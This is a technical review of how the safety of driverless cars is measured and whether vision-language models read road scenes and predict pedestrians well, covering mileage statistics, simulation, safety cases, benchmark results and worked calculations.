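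Suppose a fleet drives 275 million miles without a death, but across 55 software releases, with 5 million miles on each. If all the releases are equally safe, the rule of three lets the developer claim a rate below 3 deaths in 275 million miles, or 1.09 per 100 million. If only the latest release counts, the limit is 3 in 5 million, or 60 per 100 million, which is 55 times as high. The evidence supports a limit between these two, depending on how much the releases differ in ways that affect safety, which the mileage alone can't show.

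Most updates probably improve the car, since developers test each one before release, so the old miles still have some value as evidence. But an update can improve average driving while making one rare situation worse. Koopman raises this possibility about the school buses. If Waymo's cars began passing them only in the autumn of 2025, the earlier safe miles were driven by different software and did not predict the new version's behavior. If the cars had been doing it all along, the fault had gone undetected during those miles. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that constant changes to Waymo's software and vehicles make it hard to draw firm conclusions from its record.

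### Evidence that needs fewer miles

Developers can measure safety much sooner by counting events that are more common than deaths. Suppose human drivers have one injury crash per million miles. By the rule of three, 3 million miles without one would show that a vehicle is at least as safe by that measure. Showing a 20 per cent improvement would take about 54 million miles, instead of the 5 billion needed for deaths, and larger improvements would take fewer. This is why Waymo can cite 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, although Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, regards the overall question as open.

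Using injuries to estimate deaths assumes that deaths fall when injuries do. A computer doesn't get drunk or look at a phone, so it may avoid most ordinary collisions and still occasionally make a mistake that no human would, such as failing to recognise a person lying in the road. If it had 80 per cent fewer injury crashes than humans but each was five times as likely to kill, its death rate would equal the human one. Counting only serious injuries reduces this worry, because they are closer to deaths in severity, but they take longer to accumulate.

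Simulation lets developers test events they might otherwise wait decades to see. In February 2026 Waymo introduced the Waymo World Model, adapted from Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general-purpose generator of interactive 3D environments. Genie 3 learned from a very large and varied set of videos, so it can generate scenes that Waymo's fleet never recorded, including a tornado, an elephant and a flooded street with floating furniture. Waymo trained it further to produce lidar data as well as camera images. Engineers can change the weather with a written instruction, rearrange the other road users, or replay a real drive with the car taking a different route.

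In 2018 Koopman objected that simulation "only tests things you have thought of". The Waymo World Model partly answers this, because it can turn ordinary dashcam footage into a simulated scene, and other people's footage may contain things that Waymo's engineers never imagined. But a billion simulated miles without a crash can't go into the rule of three as if they were road miles. The total risk is

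the sum, over all situations, of (how often the situation occurs) × (how likely the car is to fail in it)

A simulator can estimate how often a car fails in a given situation, but how often cars meet that situation has to be measured in the real world. For example, if a car fails in one of every 100 simulated floods, and real cars are assumed to meet a flood once every 10 million miles, the estimate is one flood-related failure per billion miles. If cars actually meet floods ten times as often, that estimate is ten times too low. The estimate also leaves out failures in any situation that nobody simulates.

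The estimate also assumes that the car would behave the same way on a real road as in the simulator, but Waymo gives no figures for how closely the two match. This is hardest to check for the rarest scenes, since Waymo presumably has few lidar recordings of elephants to compare with its simulated ones. The simulator also generates detailed images, a kind of prediction that LeCun thinks works badly, although it only has to be accurate about the details that affect the car's driving. In *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us*, a paper about AI in weapons, Cummings (2026) argues that self-driving cars show that real-world testing is essential for finding hidden faults.

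A safety case is a structured argument that can combine all of this evidence. It starts with a claim, such as "the car will not hit a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van", and divides it into smaller claims about detection, braking and the backup system. Each smaller claim has its own evidence, which may come from track tests, simulation, engineering analysis or road data.

Dividing a claim can greatly reduce the testing needed to support it. Suppose the car hits the pedestrian only if the main system and the backup both fail, and the developer wants to show that this happens at most once in a million encounters. Testing the whole car would take 3 million encounters without a failure. If the two systems fail independently, the developer can instead show that each fails at most once in 1,000 encounters, which takes 3,000 tests of each. As with Mobileye's subsystems, the reduction is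 smaller if the two systems share a weakness.

A safety case can also cover harms that an average crash rate doesn't show. Koopman and Widen argue that an acceptable vehicle must be safer than human drivers overall, avoid negligent driving, follow industry safety standards and not shift risk onto vulnerable people. Koopman (2024) notes that 11 of the 74 robotaxi incidents that San Francisco's fire department logged were in the Tenderloin, a poor district.

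However, the argument depends on how complete its list of hazards is, so the heavy tail remains a problem. The argument is also harder to make for some parts of the car than for others. Koopman's 2018 slides show established methods for the control software and the planner, including a simple checker that is fully responsible for safety, but only question marks for machine-learned perception.

Each software release reopens part of the safety case. If engineers change only the braking controller, they can recheck the claims that depend on braking and keep most of the rest. Retraining a single end-to-end network can change its behaviour in any situation, so engineers may have to recheck every claim about how it drives.

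## Do large models read ambiguous scenes correctly?

Any such safety case includes the claim that the car reads the scene correctly. Supporters of large models expect their general knowledge to help with scenes that a detector with a fixed list of categories gets wrong. Researchers have tested this by showing models misleading scenes, and by degrading or removing the image to see whether the models' answers depend on it.

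### Familiar objects in misleading places

A Tesla driving behind a lorry loaded with traffic lights once displayed a stream of lights flying towards it. Other Teslas have braked for pictures of stop signs on billboards. Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models*, call these semantic anomalies. Each object is familiar, and the detector may name it correctly, but the arrangement leads the car to do the wrong thing.

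They built an early monitor for such cases and tested it in a driving simulator. Twice a second, an object detector turned the camera image into a list of objects and their locations, such as a traffic light on a truck. A language model then reasoned from the list alone about whether anything on it might confuse the car. The monitor caught 46 of 50 anomalies, including 15 of the 16 pictured stop signs. Two conventional methods for spotting unfamiliar input caught 30 and 48 per cent. Those methods look for images that are visually unusual or that make the detector unsure, so they can miss a clear picture of a stop sign.

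The monitor also raised an alarm in 46 per cent of its checks near ordinary traffic lights, or nearly once a second. Many of these errors started in the object detector, which sometimes listed a real stop sign as an image on a billboard. When Elhafsi and colleagues gave the language model perfect lists, it caught all 50 anomalies, and false alarms at ordinary lights fell to 15 per cent. The system's weak part in 2023 was therefore its perception, since the language model already reasoned well.

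Newer models take the image directly. Brusnicki, Pop and colleagues (2025), in *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?*, gave more than 30 of them photographs of real roads and asked whether the scene was anomalous, yes or no. They also trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL 7B, for this one task:

| Model | Anomalies caught (%) | All answers correct (%) | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
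| GPT-4 Turbo | 48 | 73 | 7.6 |
| GPT-4o | 60 | 78 | 7.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70 | 85 | 24.9 |
| GPT-5 | 77 | 83 | 28.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, untrained for the task | 48 | 55 | 1.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, trained for the task | 91 | 94 | 0.08 |

OpenAI's models improved steadily with each generation, but GPT-5 still missed almost a quarter of the anomalies. The prompt mattered about as much as the choice of model. Gemini 2.0 Flash caught 62 per cent of anomalies when asked directly, and 90 per cent when it first had to describe the street, the signs and signals, the moving objects and the weather in turn.

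The small model's 94 per cent depends partly on how "anomalous" was defined. The word is vague, and the training and test labels came from the same process, in which Gemini drafted them and people corrected them. The small model therefore learned what these labellers meant, while GPT-5 had to infer the meaning from one sentence. The small model's speed is a more useful result. It answers in 0.08 seconds, during which a car on a motorway would travel 2.4 metres, compared with 860 metres while waiting for GPT-5.

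A car must also act correctly once it recognises an odd scene. In *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies*, Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues (2026) therefore judged the car's behaviour rather than the scene. For example, a car should drive past a picture of a stop sign but stop for a charged fire hose lying across the road. They generated 235 short videos of cars behaving well or badly in such scenes. They gave an open model, Qwen3.8-27B, the first part of each video. The model chose whether the car should continue, slow, stop or wait, then compared that choice with what the car did.

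Its verdict was right for 83 per cent of the videos, against 75 per cent when the same model judged the whole video in one step. In a variant of the test, it caught 65 of 70 needless reactions, such as braking for a billboard, but only 19 of 40 missed hazards, such as driving over the hose. The model's instructions were to distinguish physical hazards from pictures of them, which may explain some of that gap, since this is a strong hint about billboards but doesn't help with hoses. Missed hazards, where the model did worse, are usually the more dangerous kind of error.

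Nearly half the videos showed bad behaviour, which is far more than any real car would produce. The monitor caught 77 per cent of the bad behaviour and wrongly flagged 12 per cent of the good. Suppose that a car on the road behaves badly in one scene out of 1,000. In 1,000 scenes, the monitor would raise

999 × 0.12 ≈ 120

false alarms and catch 0.77 of a real fault, or about 155 false alarms for each fault caught. The median answer also took 47 seconds, so for now the method suits engineers searching through recordings, who can afford to throw away false alarms.

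Some ambiguous scenes contain no odd object. A child running along a pavement may be playing in front of a parent or running away from one, and a child who is running away is more likely to end up in the road. In *SENSE-VAD*, Nguyen, Bekit and Yilmaz (2026) built simulated scenes of this kind, each paired with a normal version in which, for example, the child walks calmly beside the adult. They tested 11 systems for spotting anomalies in video, and systems that did well on unusual movement did worse on unusual relationships between people. Text in a scene can also mislead large models.

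### Right answers without a picture

A model can also answer a question about a road correctly without using the picture. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) describes *DriveBench*, a test designed to find out how often this happens. The test has 20,498 question-and-answer pairs about perception, prediction, planning and the car's own behaviour. Twelve models answered the questions with clean images, images damaged in 15 ways (such as fog, darkness or a crashed camera), and completely black images.

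Damage made little difference to most models. On questions about the car's own behaviour, people's scores fell from 70 to 54 when the images were damaged, while GPT-4o's went from 45 to 44. Black images often made little difference either:

| Model | Perception, clean image (% correct) | Perception, black image (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 59.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 59.0 | 56.5 |
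| Qwen2-VL 72B | 60.0 | 23.5 |
| People | 93.3 | not tested |

Random guessing would be right about a third of the time, so GPT-4o did far better than chance without seeing the images. It could do this because of how the questions are worded. A typical question names a camera and a position in its image, then asks whether the object there is going ahead, turning left or turning right. An object near the middle of the front camera's view is probably a car in the same lane, and such cars mostly go straight on. If 60 per cent of the objects at that position are going ahead, a model that always answers "going ahead" will be right about them 60 per cent of the time. LLaVA-1.5 answered "going ahead" whatever the picture showed.

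Free-form questions are even easier to answer plausibly without seeing the scene. "Keep a safe distance and be ready to brake" is good advice about a vehicle in front on almost any road. GPT-4o's planning answers scored 76 out of 100 with clean images and 73 with black ones. Another language model graded the answers, giving credit for a coherent explanation as well as a correct answer.

GPT-4o's equal scores don't prove that it ignored the pictures, because it may have used them on some questions and lost as many points by misreading them as it gained. The gap between its 59 per cent and people's 93 is stronger evidence of a problem, since the pictures clearly contained information that it failed to use. Qwen2-VL 72B's score, by contrast, fell sharply when the images were blacked out, as expected of a model that relies on them.

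When Xie and colleagues mentioned the damage in the question, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 13 points for dark images and for crashed cameras. Models given this hint became more likely to reply that they couldn't tell. The test marks every refusal as wrong, so this looks like a decline, though it would be an improvement in a car. GPT-4o could evidently recognise that an image was useless, but it seldom acted on this unless the question mentioned the damage.

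Newer and larger models still describe images they haven't been given. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and other leading models questions about images without attaching any. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60 per cent of the time, including the characters on car number plates. Without the images, four leading models also kept 70 to 80 per cent of their usual accuracy on six popular tests, three of them medical and none about driving. When the researchers told a model that there was no image and asked it to guess, it did markedly worse than when it answered as if it had one.

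A car's software can easily check whether a camera feed is missing, but a poor-quality feed is harder to detect, and a model given one might default to reporting a clear road.

Much of the fault lies with tests whose questions give the answer away. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) avoided such questions. Open models answered 40 to 69 per cent of its basic questions correctly with the image, but only 5 to 9 per cent without it. So these models do use pictures when they have no other way to get the answer. Unless someone has also run a driving test without the images, a high score on it is not good evidence that a model uses them.

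### What newer models do with a poor picture

By that standard, recent open models do use the images of the road. In *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026) added glare, fog, motion blur and lens smears to images from several driving tests. On questions about particular objects, such as how many there are or what they are doing, glare cut Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy from 42 to 30 per cent without a matching fall in its confidence. NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 fell from 50 to 45 per cent under glare and to 44 with a smeared lens.

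On questions from the French driving theory test, the same damage hardly affected Qwen3.5-9B, whose accuracy stayed between 54 and 56 per cent. A learner who knows the rules of the road can answer many theory questions from a glance at the picture, and perhaps the model also needed little visual detail. But even with clean images, Alpamayo 1.5 got only 46 per cent of these questions right, with two to four options per question.

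Models seem to take in the general layout of a scene better than its details. On the multiple-choice questions in *GeoDrive-Bench* (2026), three open models lost 11 to 17 points when the image was removed, but only 1 to 4 when it was blurred. A blurred photograph still shows a junction and a queue of cars, but not the hand signal from a worker by the cones that determines whether the car should go.

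In *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?*, Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar (2026) added fog, rain or snow to photographs of clear days and asked six small open models the same yes-or-no questions about each version, such as whether the driver should turn on the headlights. On average the models changed their answer 29 per cent of the time, and the least responsive model did so 13 per cent of the time. Some answers should stay the same in any weather, so the ideal figure is unknown, but 13 per cent is low for questions chosen to depend on the weather.

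The same models were better at naming things than at judging danger. At junctions, Qwen2.5-VL 7B answered 87 per cent of perception questions correctly but only 57 per cent of those about hazards. Another model of similar size, InternVL3, reached 81 per cent on hazards, so small models can do better. Adding "not" to a weather question lowered the accuracy of five of the six models to about chance or below. Engineers can avoid "not" in their own prompts, but a model's explanations are still unreliable if it confuses "should stop" with "should not stop".

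Vision-language-action models can be less sensitive to image corruption. The best planner in *GWMDriveVLA* (2026) scored 91.3 with clean images and 90.8 on average across five kinds of corruption. But most driving is easy enough to do with somewhat blurred images, and an average can hide the scenes where blur matters. In one blurred scene, a rival planner had a collision that this one avoided.

Models have improved since *DriveBench*, but it is hard to measure by how much because almost every study uses a different set of questions. The 2026 driving tests also mostly use models small enough to run in a car, so they may understate what the largest models can do. In the clearest comparison so far, which tested both models on the same road photographs, GPT-4o missed 40 per cent of anomalies and GPT-5 missed 23 per cent.

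### Distance, direction and motion

A car also has to know where things are. For a single camera, this is a problem of geometry. If an object of height H appears h pixels tall, and the camera has a focal length of f pixels, then its distance is

Z = f × H / h

The camera measures only h. With f = 1,000, a person 1.7 metres tall at 50 metres appears 34 pixels tall, and so does a child 1.1 metres tall at 32 metres. The model has to recognise which of the two it is looking at before it can tell how far away they are, so if it misidentifies something, it also gets the distance wrong.

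Small errors in h also cause larger errors in estimated distance when the person is farther away. If the software measures the adult as 32 pixels tall instead of 34, it puts him 53 metres away, an error of 3 metres. At a true distance of 100 metres, he appears 17 pixels tall, and the same two-pixel error gives 113 metres, an error of 13 metres. Several cameras, or one camera that moves, can help by providing more than one viewpoint.

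*Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) tested Qwen3.5-27B, Gemma 4 31B and GLM-4.6V-Flash with and without images. On some tasks, their scores fell by up to 60 percentage points without the image, so they were using it. On one task, all three scored zero either way. On a multiple-choice test about volume, Gemma scored 100 per cent without images because the layout of the answers revealed the correct one.

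For road scenes, Gangisetty and colleagues asked yes-or-no questions about where vehicles and pedestrians were, what they would do next and what the car should do. The best model, Qwen2.5-VL 7B, answered 79 per cent correctly. That is less impressive than it sounds. It was right on 51 per cent of the questions whose answer was "yes" and 88 per cent of those whose answer was "no". If y is the share of "yes" questions, then

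0.513 × y + 0.880 × (1 − y) = 0.788

so y is about 0.25. Someone who answered "no" to everything would have scored about 75 per cent, which is better than the other five models. On the purely spatial questions, such as whether a pedestrian is to the left, the six models scored between 48 and 75 per cent.

Motion is even harder to read from one image, because a parked car and a car moving at 30 miles per hour can look identical in a photograph. Xie and colleagues found that GPT-4o sometimes confused a pedestrian's position in the frame with his direction, describing a man on the left as walking left. They removed many questions that needed several frames, so *DriveBench* mostly doesn't test motion over time. Brusnicki and colleagues left changes over time out of their method because earlier models had handled them badly. This is a serious gap for forecasting, which relies mostly on a pedestrian's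 direction and speed.

These results support Waymo's view that a vision-language model lacks the spatial awareness to drive alone, but they don't show that camera images lack the spatial information. A network trained to estimate depth may extract much more of it from the same images than a model trained mostly to describe pictures.

### Cameras alone, or cameras with lidar and radar

Tesla argues for using cameras alone because people drive using their eyes. Roads are also designed for eyes, and a car has to read lane markings, brake lights and traffic lights whatever other sensors it carries. Tesla therefore regards understanding the image as the hard part. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, also argues that extra sensors can make a car less safe, because when they disagree with the cameras the software has to choose between them. Cameras are also cheap enough to fit to every car Tesla sells,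 which gives it a huge fleet for collecting data on rare events.

Waymo replies that each sensor covers weaknesses in the others. Lidar times the return of a laser pulse, and the distance is

distance = speed of light × time / 2

Lidar measures distance by timing how long a pulse of light takes to return. A pulse that returns after 333 billionths of a second has hit something 50 metres away, whether it is a child, an adult or a sofa. Lidar also works in the dark. Radar measures speed directly and works through heavy rain, fog and dust. *Waymo experimenting with a generative AI frontier model* (Mathews, 2025) reports that Waymo's onboard software chief told Fortune these sensors matter for safety "under all conditions".

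Bayes' rule partly answers Musk's question about disagreement. In the earlier example of the dark shape at the kerb, the camera image raised the chance that it was a child from 2 to 11 per cent. Suppose the car also has a lidar, and the two sensors err independently. If the lidar return is ten times as likely to come from a child as from a bag, the chance rises to 55 per cent. If it is ten times as likely to come from a bag, the chance falls to 1.2 per cent. Each sensor shifts the odds according to its reliability, so the software doesn't have to choose between them. But reliability changes with conditions. Software that gives a camera the same weight in low sun as at noon, or a lidar the same weight in thick fog as in clear air, will combine their measurements incorrectly.

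The dispute is easier to judge after separating failures of sensing from failures of interpretation, in which the information reached the car but the software misread it. The billboard and the lorry full of traffic lights were failures of interpretation. So was the Tempe crash, since the sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis in June 2026 after more than a dozen incidents in which, as Nguyen and colleagues recount, cars failed to recognise signs closing a ramp and drove into roadworks on a freeway. These were most likely failures of interpretation too, since the cars had lidar, radar and cameras.

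*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tested driving models in simulation by blocking a road with a large wall, usually with a full-size picture of a road printed on it. All four of the stronger models analysed went from near-perfect scores to zero. SimLingo, which uses one camera, planned its path along the printed road and correctly identified a vehicle in the picture. TransFuser++ also drove into the wall, even though it has lidar, which registers a printed wall as it would any other wall. When lorries or hay bales blocked the road instead, TransFuser++ could detect a vehicle ahead and still plan to continue at full speed.

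Tesla can fairly take this as evidence that an extra sensor is no use to a network that hasn't learned to use it. TransFuser++ succeeded 61 per cent of the time on the benchmark's unfamiliar routes, only slightly more than the 57 per cent for the camera-based HiP-AD. But Waymo can point out that the lidar did register the wall, so a separate check using those measurements could have stopped the car. A camera-only car would have had to notice that the "road" didn't shift as a real one would when the car moved towards it. TransFuser++ is also a research model, so its failures are weak evidence of how well Waymo's own software uses lidar.

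In failures of sensing, the camera doesn't record what the car needs. Glare can turn part of an image pure white, and a model can't recover a pedestrian from white pixels, however much general knowledge it has. The argument for lidar and radar is much stronger in these cases. Better cameras reduce these failures, and Waymo (2026) has moved to 17-megapixel cameras that clean themselves, but it keeps the other sensors for when a camera's view is limited. People drive in fog with only their eyes, as Tesla's argument implies, but they also crash in fog, and a driverless car is supposed to do better. A camera-only car can still be safe if it slows down or stops when it can't see, as a careful person would, but it will then be out of service more often.

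Mileage doesn't settle this dispute either. Waymo treats its mileage as proof that cameras aren't enough, but it has no comparable record of driving without lidar and radar, and Tesla's cars mostly had a person ready to take over. A fair comparison would vary the sensors but keep the software effort, roads and weather the same, and neither company has published one.

Some things are hidden from every sensor on the car. If a child is standing behind a parked van, neither cameras nor lidar can detect the child, and another sensor on the same roof wouldn't help. But a model can use general knowledge to infer that a child is more likely to be there if a ball rolls out from behind the van. A model that raises the probability of a child and slows the car has made a good forecast, but one that reports the child as present has invented an object, as the models in *Mirage* did.

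## Do large models predict people better than specialised forecasters?

A forecaster that works only from past positions can't use a ball rolling out from behind a van, a glance over the shoulder, a hand signal, a police uniform or an ambulance's flashing lights. A general model could add these to a forecast, along with people's reasons for moving, such as catching a bus that has just pulled in. So far, a vision-language model (VLM) working alone seldom clearly beats a good specialised forecaster, but it can improve one by supplying facts the forecaster lacks.

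### What a track leaves out

Vinkestijn and You (2026), in *GLANCE-LT*, looked for clues that a pedestrian would cross in PIE, a set of dashcam videos from Toronto with 1,842 labelled pedestrians. Four seconds before crossing, 73 per cent of those who went on to cross had their heads turned towards the road, compared with 37 per cent of those who didn't cross. Movement towards the road was a much weaker clue at that point, seen in 38 per cent of those who crossed and 30 per cent of those who didn't, and the gap widened only in the last two seconds.

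Suppose that 30 in 100 people near the kerb are about to cross. If one of them is moving towards the road, the chance that she will cross rises to 35 per cent. If her head is turned towards it, the chance rises further:

P(cross | head turned) = (0.3 × 0.73) / (0.3 × 0.73 + 0.7 × 0.37) ≈ 0.46

Tracks are still of some use that early. Of the people who didn't cross, 64 per cent were standing still, against 34 per cent of those who did, and any tracker can detect whether someone is standing still. Knowing only that someone is walking raises the chance that they will cross to 44 per cent, almost as much as the turned head does. If the two clues were independent, together they would raise it to 61 per cent, so the head is most useful as an addition to the track.

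The extra seconds matter because a surprised driver needs 2.5 to 3.4 seconds to stop from speeds between 30 and 70 kilometres per hour, according to calculations by Vinkestijn and You.

### Plug-and-Forecast

*Enhanced Motion Forecasting with Plug-and-Play Multimodal Large Language Models* (Luo, Ji and colleagues at Waymo, 2025) added a general model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash in most tests, to two forecasters that already worked well, Wayformer and MotionLM. The method, Plug-and-Forecast, leaves the general model unchanged. The forecasters receive each road user's recent positions, speeds and headings, plus a map and the state of any traffic lights, and output several possible trajectories.

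Gemini receives the camera images with a red box around each road user, and close-ups of each one from the past second. It then answers a fixed set of questions:

| Subject | Questions |
|---|---|
| Each vehicle | Is it an emergency vehicle? What type is it? Are its brake lights, indicators or hazard lights on? Is something hiding it? In the next three seconds, will it keep going, slow down, turn, make a U-turn, stop or stay parked? |
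| Each pedestrian | Are they jaywalking? Are they on a scooter or skateboard? Is something hiding them? In the next three seconds, will they walk along the pavement, cross, turn, stop or wait? |
| The whole scene | What are the weather, the time of day and the type of road? Is there a junction or merge ahead? |

The prompt tells Gemini to explain first, then fill in a table using only the permitted answers, and to put "unsure" unless it is certain. Software turns each row of the table into a list of ones and zeros, with a one for every answer that applies. A small trained layer converts that list into an embedding z of 128 numbers. The forecaster has its own embedding f for the same road user, and the two combine as

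f′ = f + α × z

where α is a number between −1 and 1 that another small network computes from z. If one entry of f is 0.50 and the matching entry of z is 0.40, then α = 0.8 changes the entry to 0.82, and α = 0 leaves it at 0.50. Training can therefore reduce the influence of answers that don't help. The scene answers enter in the same way at a later stage. All this adds only about 0.15 per cent to Wayformer's 7.3 million parameters.

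Luo and colleagues used two public datasets. The Waymo Open Motion Dataset has over 570 hours of driving, and the forecaster gets one second of history and predicts the next eight. The nuScenes dataset has almost 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each from Boston and Singapore, and the forecaster gets two seconds of history and predicts the next six. The table gives the average displacement error of the best of several predicted paths. Its nuScenes results are for the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro.

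| Forecaster and test | Error alone (metres) | Error with answers (metres) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wayformer, Waymo data | 0.539 | 0.528 | 2% |
| MotionLM, Waymo data | 0.574 | 0.565 | 2% |
| Wayformer, nuScenes | 1.137 | 1.093 | 4% |
| MotionLM, nuScenes | 1.247 | 1.132 | 9% |
| Wayformer, hardest tenth of Waymo data | 0.819 | 0.753 | 8% |

On the Waymo data, the average gain is about a centimetre. The gains are larger on nuScenes, a much smaller dataset, as one would expect if general knowledge partly makes up for missing examples.

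The last row looks like the best evidence that a general model helps with the long tail, but it probably overstates the benefit. If the hardest tenth of scenes improves by 0.066 metres, it accounts for about 60 per cent of Wayformer's whole gain, and the other scenes improve by an average of only about 5 millimetres. Luo and colleagues defined the hardest scenes as those where Wayformer alone had made its largest errors, which favours any second forecaster. If two equally good forecasters each had an error of 1 metre in their own random tenth of scenes and 0.5 metres in the rest, the second would have an average error of 0.55 metres in the tenth where the first did badly, so it would appear 45 per cent better. Real forecasters find many of the same scenes hard, which makes the effect smaller, but it probably still accounts for some of the 8 per cent improvement. Choosing the hard scenes by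 their content, such as every scene with an ambulance, would have avoided the problem.

Luo and colleagues also repeated the Waymo test with some of the answers left out. The table's second score, soft mAP, depends on whether the forecaster gives high confidence to the right paths across different kinds of movement, such as turning or going straight.

| Answers used | Error (metres, lower is better) | Soft mAP (higher is better) |
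|---|---|---|
| None | 0.539 | 0.446 |
| Scene only | 0.530 | 0.453 |
| Signals and intention | 0.533 | 0.453 |
| Intention and vehicle type | 0.529 | 0.449 |
| Signals and vehicle type | 0.528 | 0.457 |
| All | 0.529 | 0.457 |

Gemini's own predictions of what each road user would do did not measurably improve the forecasts once the forecaster had the signals and the vehicle type. Without the signals, most of the gain in soft mAP disappeared, but the error in metres stayed the same. A brake light or an indicator shows which manoeuvre is coming, and the forecaster can already predict fairly well from the track how the manoeuvre will unfold.

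A small network trained to recognise indicators might supply the same facts without a language model. Luo and colleagues beat MoST, an earlier forecaster that takes camera features directly, but their version of Wayformer had already matched MoST's error before they added any answers. They also did not ask where people were looking or what their gestures meant, so much of what a general model might contribute remains untested.

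Gemini is too slow to answer in real time, so the researchers also gave the forecaster answers that were one or two seconds old. The gains shrank but didn't disappear. Most of the facts in Gemini's answers stay true for a few seconds, just as the vehicle in Waymo's example keeps burning.

### Will the pedestrian cross?

The simplest way to test whether a model understands intention is to show it a pedestrian by the road and ask whether she will cross. *GPT-4V Takes the Wheel* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), an early attempt, tested OpenAI's GPT-4V on ten frames at a time from JAAD, a collection of short dashcam clips. GPT-4V was right 57 per cent of the time, against 70 per cent for the best specialised models. When it predicted a crossing it was usually right, but it missed nearly half of the people who crossed, which is more dangerous than predicting a crossing that doesn't happen.

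Better prompts made GPT-4V much more accurate. In *Pedestrian Intention Prediction via Vision-Language Foundation Models*, by Azarmi, Rezaei and Wang (2025), it scored 54 per cent when given only a bare question. Telling it to look at the pedestrian's posture raised that to 62 per cent, and adding how the car's speed had changed raised it to 72. With the best prompts, GPT-4V scored 74 per cent on busy junctions, about the same as the best specialised model's 73. On the PIE videos it scored 81 per cent, well behind the specialised model's 91, although the paper's abstract presents general models as superior. A specialised network in *Adaptive Cross-Modal Fusion with Sparse Attention for Pedestrian Crossing Intention Prediction*, by Rahman, Zhou and colleagues (2026), later reached 92 per cent on PIE, taking 17 milliseconds per pedestrian.

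The benefit of giving the model the car's speed may not carry over to a robot. People drove the cars in these videos, and they may have slowed down because the pedestrian looked ready to cross. In that case, the model's prediction was partly based on the driver's. A driverless car has to make its prediction before it brakes, so it can't use its own braking as evidence.

Newer general models do better without any training for the task. Zambare, Thanikella and Liu (2025), in *Seeing Beyond Frames*, gave Gemini 2.5 Pro continuous JAAD clips and reported 73 per cent accuracy, 3 points above the best specialised model in their comparison. But that figure depends on how many of the pedestrians crossed. Let y be their share. Gemini caught 69 per cent of them, and 96 per cent of its "crossing" answers were right, so its false alarms came to about 0.03y. Its accuracy was therefore

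0.69y + (1 − y) − 0.03y = 0.73

which gives y ≈ 0.8. Someone who answered "crossing" every time would have scored about 80 per cent. The same calculation gives about 74 per cent for the 2023 study and only about 40 per cent for Azarmi and colleagues, even though all three used JAAD, so their accuracy figures aren't comparable.

A fairer measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model rates a random pedestrian who crosses as more likely to cross than a random one who doesn't. Guessing scores 0.5 regardless of how many pedestrians cross. Gemini scored 0.77, compared with 0.70 for the best specialised model and 0.61 for GPT-4V in 2023. This is a real improvement, but the test had only 126 clips, and few people in them stayed on the pavement.

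All of these tests look ahead two seconds at most. Vinkestijn and You went further, using a VLM with 32 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-VL. They arranged eight frames from half a second of video into one picture, boxed the pedestrian in red, and listed seven things to check, including her head, the traffic light and whether anyone else was crossing. After fine-tuning the model on PIE, they combined its probability q with the probability p from TrEP, a specialised model that uses the pedestrian's movement and the car's speed:

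score = β × p + (1 − β) × q

If TrEP gives 0.3 because she isn't approaching the road, and the VLM gives 0.7 because she is looking at the road and the cars have a red light, weighting the two equally gives 0.5. The researchers tuned the weight β separately for each time horizon.

The combination was the best system at both three and four seconds, but at three seconds it beat the best specialised model by only 0.02 in AUC and 3 points in accuracy. The VLM's advantage was clearer on JAAD, which none of the systems had trained on. Predicting four seconds ahead, the VLM alone had an AUC of 0.63, which is still weak, while the best specialised model had 0.56 and most were below chance. General knowledge seems to transfer better to unfamiliar streets than learned patterns of movement do.

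Training on the task also matters for short-term predictions. In *Decoding Pedestrian Crossing Intention from Egocentric Vision via Vision Language Models*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could predict if a pedestrian would cross or give way in the next second, using virtual reality videos from the pedestrian's viewpoint. General models scored 57 to 63 per cent without training on the task, compared with 73 for a specialised network and 57 for always choosing the more common answer. Fine-tuned models reached 78 and 79 per cent, and adding the pedestrian's gaze and movement improved accuracy further. Asking a model that had not been fine-tuned to reason step by step made it less accurate. In one example, it described a shuttle as moving when the shuttle had stopped to let the pedestrian cross.

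### People in crowds

A robot on a pavement has to judge several people at once, and they may be reacting to it and to one another. *SocialNav-SUB* (Munje, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on this with 60 scenes filmed by a robot on a university campus, averaging nearly seven people each. The models received 2.5 seconds of images with each person numbered, plus an overhead map of everyone's position. They answered 4,968 multiple-choice questions about where people were, how they were moving, and whether they were interacting with the robot.

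At least five people answered the same questions, and they often disagreed. The researchers therefore scored each answer by the share of people who had chosen it. If three of five people think a pedestrian is giving way to the robot, that answer scores 0.6. Always choosing the most popular answer gives the highest possible score, 0.74 overall. The researchers also wrote simple rules for answering the questions from people's positions.

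| Source of answers | All questions | Position | Movement | Social interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular human answer | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Simple rules | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| Average person | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.47 |

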